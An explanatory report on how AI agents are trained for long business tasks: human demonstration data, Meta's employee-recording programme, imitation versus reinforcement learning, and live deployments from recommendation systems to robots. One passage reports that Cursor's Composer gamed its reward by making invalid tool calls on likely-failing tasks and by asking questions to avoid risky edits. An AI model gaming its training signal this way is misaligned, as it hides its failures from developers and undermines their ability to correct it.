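Developers get human demonstrations from specialist firms, from contractors' past work and, in at least one prominent case, from their own staff.

Barber and Denain name Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing as companies that used to sell mainly human-labelled data and now also sell training environments. One product is the "gold trajectory", a human-checked example of a successfully completed task. Their interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and controlling quality. One worry was that contractors might secretly use language models, so that a buyer paying for human work would get another model's work instead.

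The reported prices of $200 to $2,000 are for training tasks, not recordings. Wages give a rough idea of what a recording might cost. At $100 an hour, a 40-hour week of expert work costs $4,000, so 1,000 such weeks cost $4 million before any checking or explanation. An employer that records work its staff would do anyway avoids almost all of this expense.

OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI asked contractors to upload real documents, presentations, spreadsheets and code they had finished in current or past jobs, according to reports based on an investigation by the magazine *WIRED*. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* says that contractors also had to supply the original request for the work. The reports differ on the purpose. Outlook Business mentions both training and evaluation, while El.kz's *OpenAI is asking contractors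 to upload work from past jobs* (2026) describes an effort to measure models against human professionals. A request paired with a finished file is well suited to evaluation but less useful for behaviour cloning, because it omits the steps in between.

The contractors had to remove confidential and personal information themselves, using a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing". Legal experts cited by Storyboard18 see a serious risk in relying on contractors to recognise what is confidential. A consultant may be willing to share an old presentation, but it may belong to a former employer and contain a client's plans, and neither the employer nor the client has agreed to the upload.

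In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that new software would capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes to help train agents that do office work (Reuters, *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data*, 2026). The software also took occasional screenshots. Meta said that models were good at coding but still struggled with ordinary actions such as choosing from a dropdown menu. It promised safeguards and said it would not use the data in performance reviews.

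Meta employees initially could not refuse the monitoring. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that Meta's chief technology officer told an employee there was no way to opt out on a company laptop. The company was also planning to cut about 10% of its workforce, and some staff feared they were training their replacements. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes workers as anxious about both the monitoring and the layoffs.

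More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. An engineer then discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, which included private conversations and performance data, as Engadget's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* reports. Meta suspended the programme and said that participation would be optional if it returned. The programme was still suspended in September.

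Meta has not explained whether the recordings trained any model, and Token Runner found contradictory accounts. The case therefore can't be used to judge the value of such data, only the difficulty of collecting it. Privacy measures also change what the data covers. If staff pause the recording whenever they handle salaries, complaints or contracts, an agent trained to imitate them will have no examples of that work. These gaps are harder to avoid in long recordings, because a week of anyone's work is likely to include confidential material and messages from people who never agreed to be recorded.

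### Recordings before, or instead of, reinforcement learning

Vedder argues that imitation should come before reinforcement learning. Language models developed in this order. Pre-training came first, followed by training on selected examples, many of them from low-paid workers at data companies, and then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. He expects robots to follow the same path, with reinforcement learning done in simulators.

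Vedder includes the second stage because copying leaves particular faults. A model learns to produce a plausible answer even when it lacks the correct one, because a confident guess often resembles the example more than an admission of ignorance does. It can also treat habits as causes. If managers always order ice cream in the week they put up the summer decorations, a copying agent may order ice cream in response to the decorations. Reinforcement learning penalises such mistakes when they lead to failure. Vedder also considers it impractical for people to correct robots by the DAgger method on every new task until the robots are reliable.

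For slow tasks, recordings can provide a good starting policy and so reduce the number of updates needed later, but the policy still needs further training through practice, either in a simulator or on the real task. Without a realistic simulator, the developer must either wait for real episodes or accept the policy's faults.

Training on recordings alone makes the most sense where trial and error works worst. Barber and Denain's interviewees preferred copying when good trajectories were easy to produce but attempts were hard to grade reliably, or when attempts at the same task were too alike to compare. A single good example can be enough to learn from, so an experienced manager can demonstrate a well-run quarter even though nobody could run the same quarter 16 times. If the work is routine and matching a competent person is good enough, a company may not need reinforcement learning.

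Results so far do not show that recordings of people can fully replace trial and error on long tasks. OpenCUA's tasks were short, and its best model trained using only human actions failed about two-thirds of them. Zou and colleagues got stronger results, but their teacher was an AI model, and developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train such models. The student avoided trial and error partly because the teacher had probably already done it.

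The AI researcher Beren Millidge, quoted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), sees the whole market for experts' questions, answers and reasoning as a bad sign. He considers the billions of dollars spent on it a return to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote experts' knowledge into rules. Developers now have models copy examples of that knowledge instead. Millidge concludes that models still lack the core of learning that a human-level AI would need, and he now expects such an AI slightly later than he did before.

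Patel adds that people do not have to rehearse every piece of software they might use. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job, rehearsing software in advance is pointless, and if they will not, human-level AI is not close. His example is a biologist who decides whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. A developer could train a model to do this, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the job includes many other such small tasks. Building a separate training process for each one would cost more than it saves.

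Patel accepts that it is more efficient to teach a model common tools such as web browsers once than to have every copy learn them at every company, but he thinks that most jobs depend more on company-specific knowledge. The results of Zou and colleagues count somewhat against his view, because training on fewer than 3,000 command-line trajectories also improved scores on customer service and business automation benchmarks. But those benchmarks do not test whether a model can pick up one laboratory's habits over several months.

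Apprentices and junior doctors also learn by watching experts, so needing demonstrations is not in itself a sign of poor learning. But current models need far more demonstrations than people do. A new employee can learn a company's software without watching tens of thousands of recordings. A developer can collect that many for common office programs but not for a job that only five people in the world do, so Millidge and Patel's objection matters most for rare and highly specific work.

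### Whether a copy can be better than its source

The guarantee from Foster and colleagues limits only how much worse a copy can be than the expert. Several mechanisms can make the copy better than the expert.

A model that copies many people can average out their individual mistakes. Suppose many bookkeepers each get 98% of entries right and make their mistakes independently. Each would complete a 100-entry job without error about 13% of the time. A model that learned from all of them and always chose the most common action would get almost every entry right. This works only when most people choose correctly, so if most bookkeepers misunderstand the same tax rule, the model will copy their mistake.

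Developers can also remove mistakes from the training data, as Wang and colleagues did with the steps that the reviewer flagged, so that the model learns from the better part of each person's work. A model can also combine several people's skills, for instance by writing code like a programmer and checking invoices like an accountant within one project. Because it can work through the night and run in many copies, a company may get more work done even if each decision is no better than a person's.

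A teacher's failed attempts can also be useful training data. In a sample of 100 of TerminalHorizon's tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded only half the time, yet the final training set included 93% of its attempts. If that success rate held for all the tasks, at least 1,300 of the 2,852 trajectories ended in failure. The student still improved, probably because a failed project can contain many sensible steps. Zou and colleagues do not report the teacher's benchmark scores, so it is unclear whether the student overtook it.

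None of these mechanisms reliably produces a strategy that is absent from the recordings. Copying and offline reinforcement learning share this limit. If every recorded manager raises prices before Christmas when cutting them would earn more, someone would have to cut prices in at least one shop and compare the takings to find this out.

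## Reinforcement learning in online services, transport and stock control

Several companies have let learned policies make decisions that affect real customers and measured the results. For a deployment to count as good evidence, the policy should have controlled live decisions, and the company should have compared it with the system it replaced. Rawat also looks for documentation of how the policy reached production, what safeguards it had and how the company measured its effect.

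Few cases meet this standard. Many papers that call their results "real-world" tested the policy only in a simulator or on historical data. One study of share trading used a year and a half of detailed records from the Nasdaq exchange but never traded live. Rawat found gains ranging from tens of percent to more than 100% in such tests. Gains over live systems that companies had already tuned were typically one or two percent.

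### Nominating videos at YouTube

YouTube's policy selected candidate videos for the recommendations page from a catalogue of millions. Other programs also suggested candidates, and a separate model ranked them all and built the page. The policy's reward reflected what the user watched over the next 4 to 10 hours, the effective length of an episode. The policy trained continuously on logs less than a day old, with importance weights because other recommenders had made many of the logged choices.

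An ordinary policy gradient learns to pick the single best video, but YouTube needed a list. If the policy draws K videos at random, a video with probability π appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − π)^K. To improve the whole list, the team multiplied each video's update by

K · (1 − π)^(K − 1)

With K = 16, a video the policy picks 0.1% of the time gets a multiplier of about 15.8, while one it picks half the time gets 0.0005. The policy therefore stops promoting videos that are already certain to appear, so other videos can appear too.

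In a live test, this change increased watch time by 0.85% compared with the previous production model, although people viewed 0.16% fewer videos. Importance weights alone had not detectably changed watch time. Loosening the cap on those weights reduced watch time by 0.52%, more than half the size of the new method's gain. As Rawat points out, the team did not test whether planning for users' later behaviour caused the improvement. The result is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning handles long horizons well.

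### Matching drivers and riders

Ride-hailing companies gather open requests and free drivers every few seconds and pair them with an optimiser. Sending the nearest driver to each rider in turn can waste time. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which driver B is two minutes from the first rider and driver A is three minutes away. A second rider then appears, five minutes from B and ten from A. If B has already gone to the first rider, the two pickups take 12 minutes in total, whereas sending A to the first rider and B to the second takes 8.

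A match also determines where the driver will be afterwards. The Chinese company DiDi used reinforcement learning to estimate how much this matters. Its system keeps a table of values V, the income that a driver in each location can expect for the rest of the day. The optimiser scores each possible pair roughly as

chance of completing the trip × [fare + γ · V(destination) − V(current location) − pickup penalty]

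after putting the parts on a common scale and weighting them. Suppose a driver's current location has a value of €50. A €20 trip to the airport, where the value is €60, scores 30 before the other adjustments, with γ = 1. A €24 trip to a quiet suburb with a value of €30 scores only 4, so the optimiser prefers the airport despite the lower fare.

An episode is one driver's working day, but DiDi's system updates the table every ten seconds during the day. Each update moves the value of a trip's starting point towards the fare plus the value of its destination. The optimiser makes new matches every two seconds.

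DiDi tested the system by switching between it and the old one every three hours, a design called a switchback experiment. Testing it on half the riders in a city would have been misleading, because both halves compete for the same drivers. Over two weeks in five cities, the new system raised driver income by an average of 1.3%, according to Rawat, with results for individual cities ranging from −0.7% to +2.0%. Three-hour periods cannot show slow effects, such as drivers leaving the company after a few months.

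The American company Lyft also estimated values for individual drivers and updated them in real time. It began the project during the COVID-19 pandemic, when supply and demand were changing quickly. After weeks of switchback experiments in most of Lyft's markets, Azagirre and colleagues estimated that the new system added more than $30 million a year in revenue. Lyft introduced it everywhere in 2021.

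### Ordering stock with replayed history

Stock control is closer to running the shop, because an order may take weeks to arrive and longer to sell. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, avoided this wait by turning Amazon's records into a simulator. Their policy decides each week how much of each product to order. The reward is the week's cash flow:

price × min(demand, stock) − unit cost × quantity ordered

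Training works as follows:

1. Take each product's recorded demand, prices, costs and delivery times.
2. Add the demand that Amazon missed when the product was out of stock. If 5% of visitors to its page normally buy it and 400 people visited while it was sold out, add 20 units.
3. Run the new policy through this history and calculate the stock and cash flow that its orders would have produced.
4. Calculate how a small change in each of the policy's parameters would have changed the total reward, then adjust the parameters.

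The fourth step is possible because the simulator consists of simple arithmetic that a program can differentiate. Differentiating the simulator also avoids most of the credit-assignment problem, because the program can calculate how each order affected later cash flow instead of inferring it from many random attempts.

The replay is realistic only if the policy's orders would not have changed demand, prices or delivery times. This is plausible when the policy chooses order quantities. Orders also leave prices unchanged if the retailer matches its competitors' prices, as in Madeka and colleagues' model. The shop's agent could practise ordering lemonade on ten years of records within minutes, but it could not learn to price bread this way, because changing the price would change demand.

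Madeka and colleagues report that their method outperformed standard ordering rules in simulations and real deployments. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to other problems, including managing perishable goods and choosing between two suppliers.

Alibaba has used reinforcement learning for stock control on a very large scale. According to *DeepStock* (2026), one algorithm was managing the replenishment of every product on the company's main retail platform by October 2025. That amounts to more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. The neural network sets a target stock level, and the system orders the difference:

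order = max(target − stock on hand − stock already ordered, 0)

Staff can therefore check a familiar number instead of an unexplained order. The format also made training easier. With it, one standard algorithm needed 7 trials of different settings to beat a rival method, down from 32. Alibaba retrains the policy about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, and its offline tests used 90-day episodes.

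In a pilot on a tenth of Alibaba's international products, goods spent 9.5 fewer days in stock. After the full rollout, the reduction was one day for international products and two for domestic ones, with no increase in shortages. Rawat notes that Alibaba hand-picked the pilot products, which may explain why the pilot's reduction was so much larger. For the rollout, Alibaba compared the policy with a simulation of the old system. It estimates that the smaller inventory saves about 13 million renminbi a year in capital costs.

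### Learning from programmers' reactions

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. An episode is a single suggestion, and the outcome is known as soon as the user accepts or rejects it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the training with a simple reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

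0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

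Cursor uses a similar process for Composer, its coding model, which it can update every five hours. Composer does longer tasks, but users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports a live comparison in which 2.28% more of the trained model's edits stayed in the code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

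The model also found ways to avoid bad rewards. The training program originally discarded attempts with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. The team corrected both faults in the reward. Developers can find such problems quickly when a new version comes out every few hours. If the shop's agent found a similar loophole, the owner might not notice until the end of the quarter.

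Cursor's team was still adapting this process to agents that work for hours without user feedback. Cursor attributes the gains of a later model, Composer 2.5, to more training, more complex reinforcement learning environments and new methods. Composer 2.5 averaged 6.7 minutes per task on a set of coding tests, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, so the tasks are still short compared with most business projects.

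### A large advantage over a weak rival

Service orchestration is the automatic management of computing services, such as deciding how many copies of a program to run and on which machines. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to orchestration for more than a decade, but companies do not use the learned policies at scale. The usual explanation is that these policies perform badly when measurements arrive late or workloads change.

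Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, tested this explanation on three influential systems. DeepRM allocates computing resources to jobs, Decima schedules jobs made up of dependent stages, and a system by Rossi and colleagues adjusts the number and size of a program's copies. They applied three disturbances to each: delayed measurements, a workload with more very large jobs, and small harmful errors in the policy's input. Before running the tests, they registered nine predictions that the learned system's performance would fall more than that of the conventional system supplied with its software.

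Seven of the nine predictions failed, but this is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than it first appears, because some of the conventional systems used for comparison were poor. When measurements were delayed by ten seconds, the simple rule supplied with Rossi's simulator alternated between running too many copies and too few, because it was reacting to conditions that had already changed. The learned policy cost 965 units less than this rule.

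Khilji and colleagues then built a controller to the specification used by Kubernetes, the most widely deployed software for this work. It ignored deviations of less than 10% and waited five minutes before removing copies, so it did not repeatedly add and remove them. Against this controller, the learned policy's advantage fell to 23 units. The table shows each rival's cost minus the learned policy's cost, so a negative number means that the rival had the lower cost.

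| Condition | Simple rule | Kubernetes-style controller |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −86 | −32 |
| Delayed measurements | +965 | +23 |
| More very large jobs | −106 | −52 |
| Errors in the policy's input | −91 | −37 |

The team also tried eight configurations of the Kubernetes-style controller. Even under delay, the controller had a lower cost than the learned policy in most configurations, and the learned policy's advantage never exceeded 62 units. The learned policy also had a practical problem that barely affected its measured cost. In normal conditions, it changed the setup about 1,500 times per test period, compared with 56 for the simple rule, but these changes had a weight of only 1% in the cost.

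The other two systems did better, though their results were also hard to interpret. Under delay, DeepRM's rival did nothing in 69% of steps because of how the test handled outdated actions. Handling those actions differently reduced DeepRM's advantage by 63%. Decima beat a stronger scheduler in all four conditions. Its published 21% improvement came from a live test on 25 machines, but the released software isn't enough to reconstruct that test. In the released simulator, Decima was only 3.0% better than the strongest rival supplied.

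Khilji and colleagues tested only three systems, all in simulators that leave out important features of real data centres, such as programs competing for the same hardware, so their study does not show that reinforcement learning is unsuitable for service orchestration. It does show that a large reported advantage may depend mostly on comparison with a weak alternative. The shop's agent, for example, would look impressive next to a manager who reordered milk only after it had run out. DiDi and YouTube compared their policies with systems they already relied on, so their gains of about 1% are more convincing than the much larger gains in many simulations.

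### What the live systems have in common

In most of these deployments, the policy handled one narrow task inside a larger system. YouTube's policy selected candidate videos, DiDi's estimated the value of locations and Alibaba's set stock targets, while conventional software did the rest. A narrow role limits the damage from a bad decision and leaves fewer possibilities to explore. Composer has more freedom, but a programmer directs its work and Cursor tests each new version before release.

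Frequent feedback and heavy traffic made learning fast, and the traffic also made small improvements measurable. Suppose the shop's daily profit varies with a standard deviation of 20% of its average, and the owner alternates daily between the old and new policies. If the days are independent, the owner needs about 12,500 days, or 34 years, for an 80% chance of detecting a 1% gain at the usual 5% significance level. A 12% gain would take about three months to detect. A small business therefore needs a much larger improvement than DiDi does to tell whether a new policy works.

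This helps explain why nearly all the confirmed deployments in Rawat's survey come from a few large technology companies. Finance appears only through tests on historical data, and healthcare does not appear. Companies are more likely to publish successes than failures, so these cases do not show how often such projects succeed.

### Decisions that take weeks

Two other cases in Rawat's survey involve longer episodes. Meta used reinforcement learning to improve automatic bidding for advertisements, in campaigns that could last a week. It kept its existing bidding formula and let the method adjust only a couple of dozen parameters. For two weeks, it added small random changes to the bids in some campaigns, which lowered performance by about 0.5% and produced records of about 200,000 campaigns with 1.2 billion decisions. Meta then trained offline with a variant of conservative Q-learning and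 used a simulator to choose which trained version to deploy.

In two live tests, each a week long, the new parameters improved Meta's performance measure by 0.17% and 0.16%. Long campaigns did not slow the training much, because thousands ran in parallel and the method needed only one round of data collection. The policy also received frequent feedback from the auctions during each campaign, so it did not have to learn from the final result alone.

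A Chinese budget hotel chain was in a situation closer to the shop's. Its policy set the average discount on rooms for each future night, with bookings open for 90 days. The designers divided the 90 days into ten periods and described the hotel's position by one of 11 levels of revenue per room. With three possible discounts, the policy had to learn only 10 × 11 × 3 = 330 values. It averaged the revenue that had followed each choice, starting from three months of earlier reservations. An optimiser then divided the rooms among booking channels.

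Each episode lasted 90 days, but every night's stay had its own booking period, so an episode ended at each hotel every day and the policy could be updated daily. The policy usually chose the discount with the best record and occasionally tried one that was one step higher or lower. In a four-month pilot at five hotels in Shanghai, revenue per available room was 11.8% higher than at a weighted combination of similar hotels. The chain adopted the system afterwards.

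Five hotels are a small sample, and about 70% of guests booked within three days of their stay, so most of the feedback came much sooner than the 90-day period suggests. None of the deployments in Rawat's survey had an agent make a wide range of business decisions over several weeks and learn from the final results. An agent that also chose suppliers, products and staff would have to choose among far more than 330 combinations. It would also have fewer results to learn from, because a shop cannot start a separate quarter each day.

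## Reinforcement learning in plants, robots and laboratories

An online service produces thousands of results an hour, but an agent controlling a cooling plant or a robot arm has to wait for water to cool or a gripper to move before it gets a result. Most successful projects with physical equipment have either trained the agent in a simulator or limited it to tasks whose results arrive within minutes.

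### Cooling two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane Technologies. The agent controlled chiller plants, which cool the water used for air conditioning, at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes it received 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and flow rates. Its reward was higher when the plant used less energy.

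The team had no accurate simulator, so it trained the agent entirely on data from the real plants. It started with less than a year of records from the existing controller, which followed fixed rules. Those rules rarely varied many of the settings, so the neural network learned to predict energy use from other measurements and ignored the settings. Engineers found the fault by altering one setting and checking whether the network's predictions changed correctly. They gave the network fewer, better-chosen inputs and then trained it only on data from days when the agent was in control. This dataset was about a tenth the size but covered a much wider range of settings. The plant produced around 300 samples a day, and the team retrained the network daily.

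The agent chose its settings in four steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations that satisfied 59 limits on the settings.
2. Several networks predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 measurements that also had limits.
3. It discarded combinations that were likely to break a limit, and treated disagreement between the networks as extra risk.
4. It usually picked the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty for disagreement. Occasionally it favoured a combination on which the networks disagreed, in order to learn more.

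The agent and the rules controlled each plant on alternate days for three months. The team ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The agent used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building, and it stayed within the limits about as often as the rules did. Trane had tuned the rules beforehand, so they were a reasonable baseline. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines run close to capacity. The savings from these three months between seasons may therefore not predict those over a full year.

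The agent could learn from so little data partly because its network predicted only 15 minutes ahead. A hand-written rule set the number of chillers running, because they were not supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours. The team left the chillers' rotation order out of the experiment because its effects last for weeks. The trial therefore shows that an agent can learn on real equipment, but it did not test learning from long-delayed effects.

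Rawat classifies the trial as two live experiments rather than a lasting rollout. The survey also does not count Google's earlier data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, because Rawat found no public primary source showing that the controller used it.

### A chemical plant that kept its agent

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, announced that an agent had run part of a chemical plant for 35 days (Yokogawa, 2022). The plant, which now belongs to ENEOS Materials, uses a distillation column to purify butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Conventional controllers had failed to manage two of its valves, so operators had adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible.

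The agent learned in a simulator that engineers built from plant data. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article produced with Yokogawa's support, gives a plant manager's account of what happened next. For six months, operators reviewed the agent's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The agent then controlled the valves directly from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators never took over manually, and all the product met the specification. Existing alarms and safety systems stayed active, and operators could switch the agent off. Some phoned during the run to ask whether to switch it off, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

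The policy was trained elsewhere and did not learn by trial and error during the 35-day test. Engineers used the results to improve it, and a revised version started work in April 2022, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the system after almost a year of operation. By 2026, the manager said, it had been running for more than four years.

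Steam use fell by about 40% compared with manual control, according to the plant's owner and its supplier. Neither describes an alternate-day test like the one for the cooling plants, so other changes at the plant may explain part of the saving. The evidence that the system works reliably is stronger, since a plant would be unlikely to keep a controller for four years if it regularly spoiled the product.

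Two other well-known controllers also learned in simulation. Loon, a company that carried internet equipment on stratospheric balloons, used an agent to steer them by changing altitude to catch different winds, until it closed in 2021. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained an agent to control the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma in a tokamak, an experimental fusion device, and then ran it on the real machine in a research demonstration. Both projects could build their simulators from known physics and weather records.

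### Robots that practise for an hour or two

Simulators are less reliable for tasks that involve flexible cables, friction or tight fits, so some teams train robots directly on the real task. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a different team from the one behind the cooling trial, introduced a method called HIL-SERL. All the practice takes place on the real robot, with help from a person:

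1. The person steers the robot through good and bad examples, which takes about five minutes. From camera images of these, a small network learns to recognise success and can then provide the reward.
2. The person demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises. When it gets stuck or is about to cause trouble, the person takes over for a moment with a hand controller.
4. The training program learns the value of each action from the demonstrations, the corrections and the robot's own attempts, and keeps updating the policy while the robot works.

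Half of each training batch comes from demonstrations and corrections, and half from the robot's practice. Because the method learns action values, it can use the same recorded movement many times, even after the policy has changed. The person intervenes often at first and less as the robot improves.

The table compares HIL-SERL with a policy that imitated the person and was trained with the same number of episodes and corrections.

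| Task | Hours of practice | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting the top panel of a shelf | 1 | 35% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Handing an object from one arm to the other | 2.5 | 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt over pulleys | 6 | 2% | 100% |

Each result comes from 100 trials, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Most other tasks also took one to two and a half hours. The robot finished in 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 seconds for imitation, because discounting makes an early success worth more than a late one.

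Without human demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded on any of the three tasks the team used for this comparison. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, it learned to flip an object in a pan perfectly, but it inserted the memory card only 48% of the time and never assembled the dashboard.

Keeping attempts short was just as important. If inserting a memory card and resetting the scene takes 15 seconds, an hour and a half is enough for 360 attempts. If each attempt took a week, a single team would need almost seven years to make 360. For the complete shelf, the team avoided long attempts by training three short policies separately and connecting them with scripted movements. The combined system assembled the shelf in 10 out of 10 trials, compared with 1 out of 10 for imitation.

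### Learning from everything the robot has done

A robot folding laundry may need several minutes per attempt. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trained a robot on such tasks with a method called RECAP. The starting policy was a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. It had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots and tasks.

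RECAP then improves it in rounds:

1. The robot attempts the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A second network, the value function, learns from all the data so far to predict how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts get a very low value.
3. The program labels each recorded action "positive" or "negative", depending on whether it brought success closer than expected. Corrections always count as positive.
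4. The policy learns to predict the recorded actions from the images, the instruction and these labels. In use, it receives the label "positive" and so produces the kind of action that helped.

Step 4 is ordinary supervised learning, so data from people and from every earlier version of the policy remains useful. Bad actions also help, because the policy learns what a "negative" action looks like. The method resembles the Decision Transformer, but the label depends on how an action compares with expectations rather than on the total return. When the team applied PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, to the same data, it had to keep changes to the policy very small to keep training stable, and it had trouble improving the policy.

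Two rounds produced large gains. For T-shirts and shorts, each round used 300 attempts without corrections, and the number of items folded per hour rose by 50%. For cardboard boxes, each round used 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. Output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, output more than doubled and failures fell by about half.

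If each box took a week instead of at most ten minutes, practice would still take only two weeks with 960 robots, because there were so few rounds, but it would take more than nine years with four robots. People also had to judge every attempt, make corrections and reset the scene.

### Fleets of robots

In 2026, developers increasingly used many robots at once to collect those attempts. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy for eight tasks on 16 robots. The four longer tasks, such as brewing tea and making a cocktail, took three to five minutes. The policy first learned offline from demonstrations, old attempts and examples of people exploring likely failures. The robots then practised for four hours, with people stepping in when necessary, and produced about 60 robot-hours of new data.

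On the longer tasks, evaluators scored each stage of an attempt. The average score was 0.68 after imitation, 0.79 after offline reinforcement learning and 0.91 after live practice. Three robots practised each task for four hours, enough time for at most 180 four-minute attempts per task. The paper's overall average of 0.95 is harder to interpret because it combines these partial scores with success rates on shorter tasks.

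*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes practice with up to 96 robots. Once demonstrations and corrections had produced a reasonable policy, people only marked successes and failures and reset the scenes. The training program took the last few seconds before each failure, searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments, and trained the policy to copy what the successful robots did at those moments. For example, when one robot failed to fit a charger into a box, the policy could learn from another robot that had succeeded.

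This is imitation of the robots' own successes rather than reinforcement learning in the usual sense, but the two are close. A policy gradient with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and no baseline would also reinforce only the actions in successful attempts. With 96 robots, the success rate at packing a phone and its accessories, which takes two to three minutes, rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The average success rate over five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. The tests used two robots that were not used in training, with 120 trials per task, so the policy had not merely adapted to particular machines. It also did better than people steering the robots by remote control, who succeeded about 81% of the time.

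The 96-robot fleet had a fault every 22 minutes on average. The software restarted only the affected robot, and the fleet lost 1.3% of its total robot time to faults. If every fault had stopped the whole fleet, doubling the number of robots would have roughly doubled the share of time lost. Any slow task with many copies running in parallel needs similar protection, because longer episodes leave more time for something to break.

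Other developers train less of the model. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence published a method that leaves the large vision-language-action model unchanged and trains a small policy on a compact summary of what the model has computed. After minutes or hours of practice, robots using the method completed the most precise stages of four tasks up to three times as fast. Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend* describes robots that practise around the clock on production tasks, but this is the manufacturer's account of its own product. Human help remains common. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a newer relative of HIL-SERL, starts with 20 demonstrations and uses human corrections during practice.

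### Why laboratories choose experiments differently

A robot needs a policy because every attempt starts from a slightly different situation, whereas a chemist looking for the best reaction temperature needs only one good setting. Laboratories that automate such searches mostly use Bayesian optimization, which picks each new experiment using a statistical model of the results so far. For every untested setting, the model predicts the result and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction.

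Suppose a reaction can run at any whole degree from 60 °C to 100 °C, and each experiment takes a day. Testing all 41 temperatures would take 41 days, so the laboratory starts with 60, 80 and 100 °C, which give 40%, 70% and 60% yields of the desired product. It then fits a Gaussian process, a model in which similar temperatures tend to give similar yields. Before any experiments, the model in this example predicts a yield of 50% at every temperature, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and a correlation of 0.61 between yields at temperatures 20 degrees apart.

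The expected improvement of a new experiment is the average amount by which it would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero:

EI = (μ − best) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), with z = (μ − best) / σ

Here μ is the predicted yield and σ its standard deviation. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z.

| Temperature | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
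|---|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | 57.1% | 2.7 points | 0.0 points |
| 85 °C | 71.7% | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 90 °C | 70.0% | 2.7 points | 1.0 points |
| 95 °C | 65.6% | 2.1 points | 0.0 points |

The fourth experiment should therefore run at about 85 °C. The model predicts no gain at 90 °C, but an experiment there would still have some value, because the true yield might be higher than predicted. After each result, the laboratory updates the model and recalculates the table. If one point of yield is worth €1,000 and an experiment costs €500, the laboratory should stop when no temperature offers an expected improvement above half a point, which could easily happen within a week.

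A policy gradient would be a poor choice here, because even with 20 benches the laboratory would need 26 days to collect the 512 attempts for the first update. Bayesian optimization can learn from every experiment and never has to discard old results as stale. However, its statistical model may make wrong predictions with high confidence if a narrow peak lies between two tested temperatures. The model also becomes less useful when there are dozens of settings, or when the choice is hard to express in numbers, such as which molecule to make or which question to ask next.

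### Language models that direct experiments

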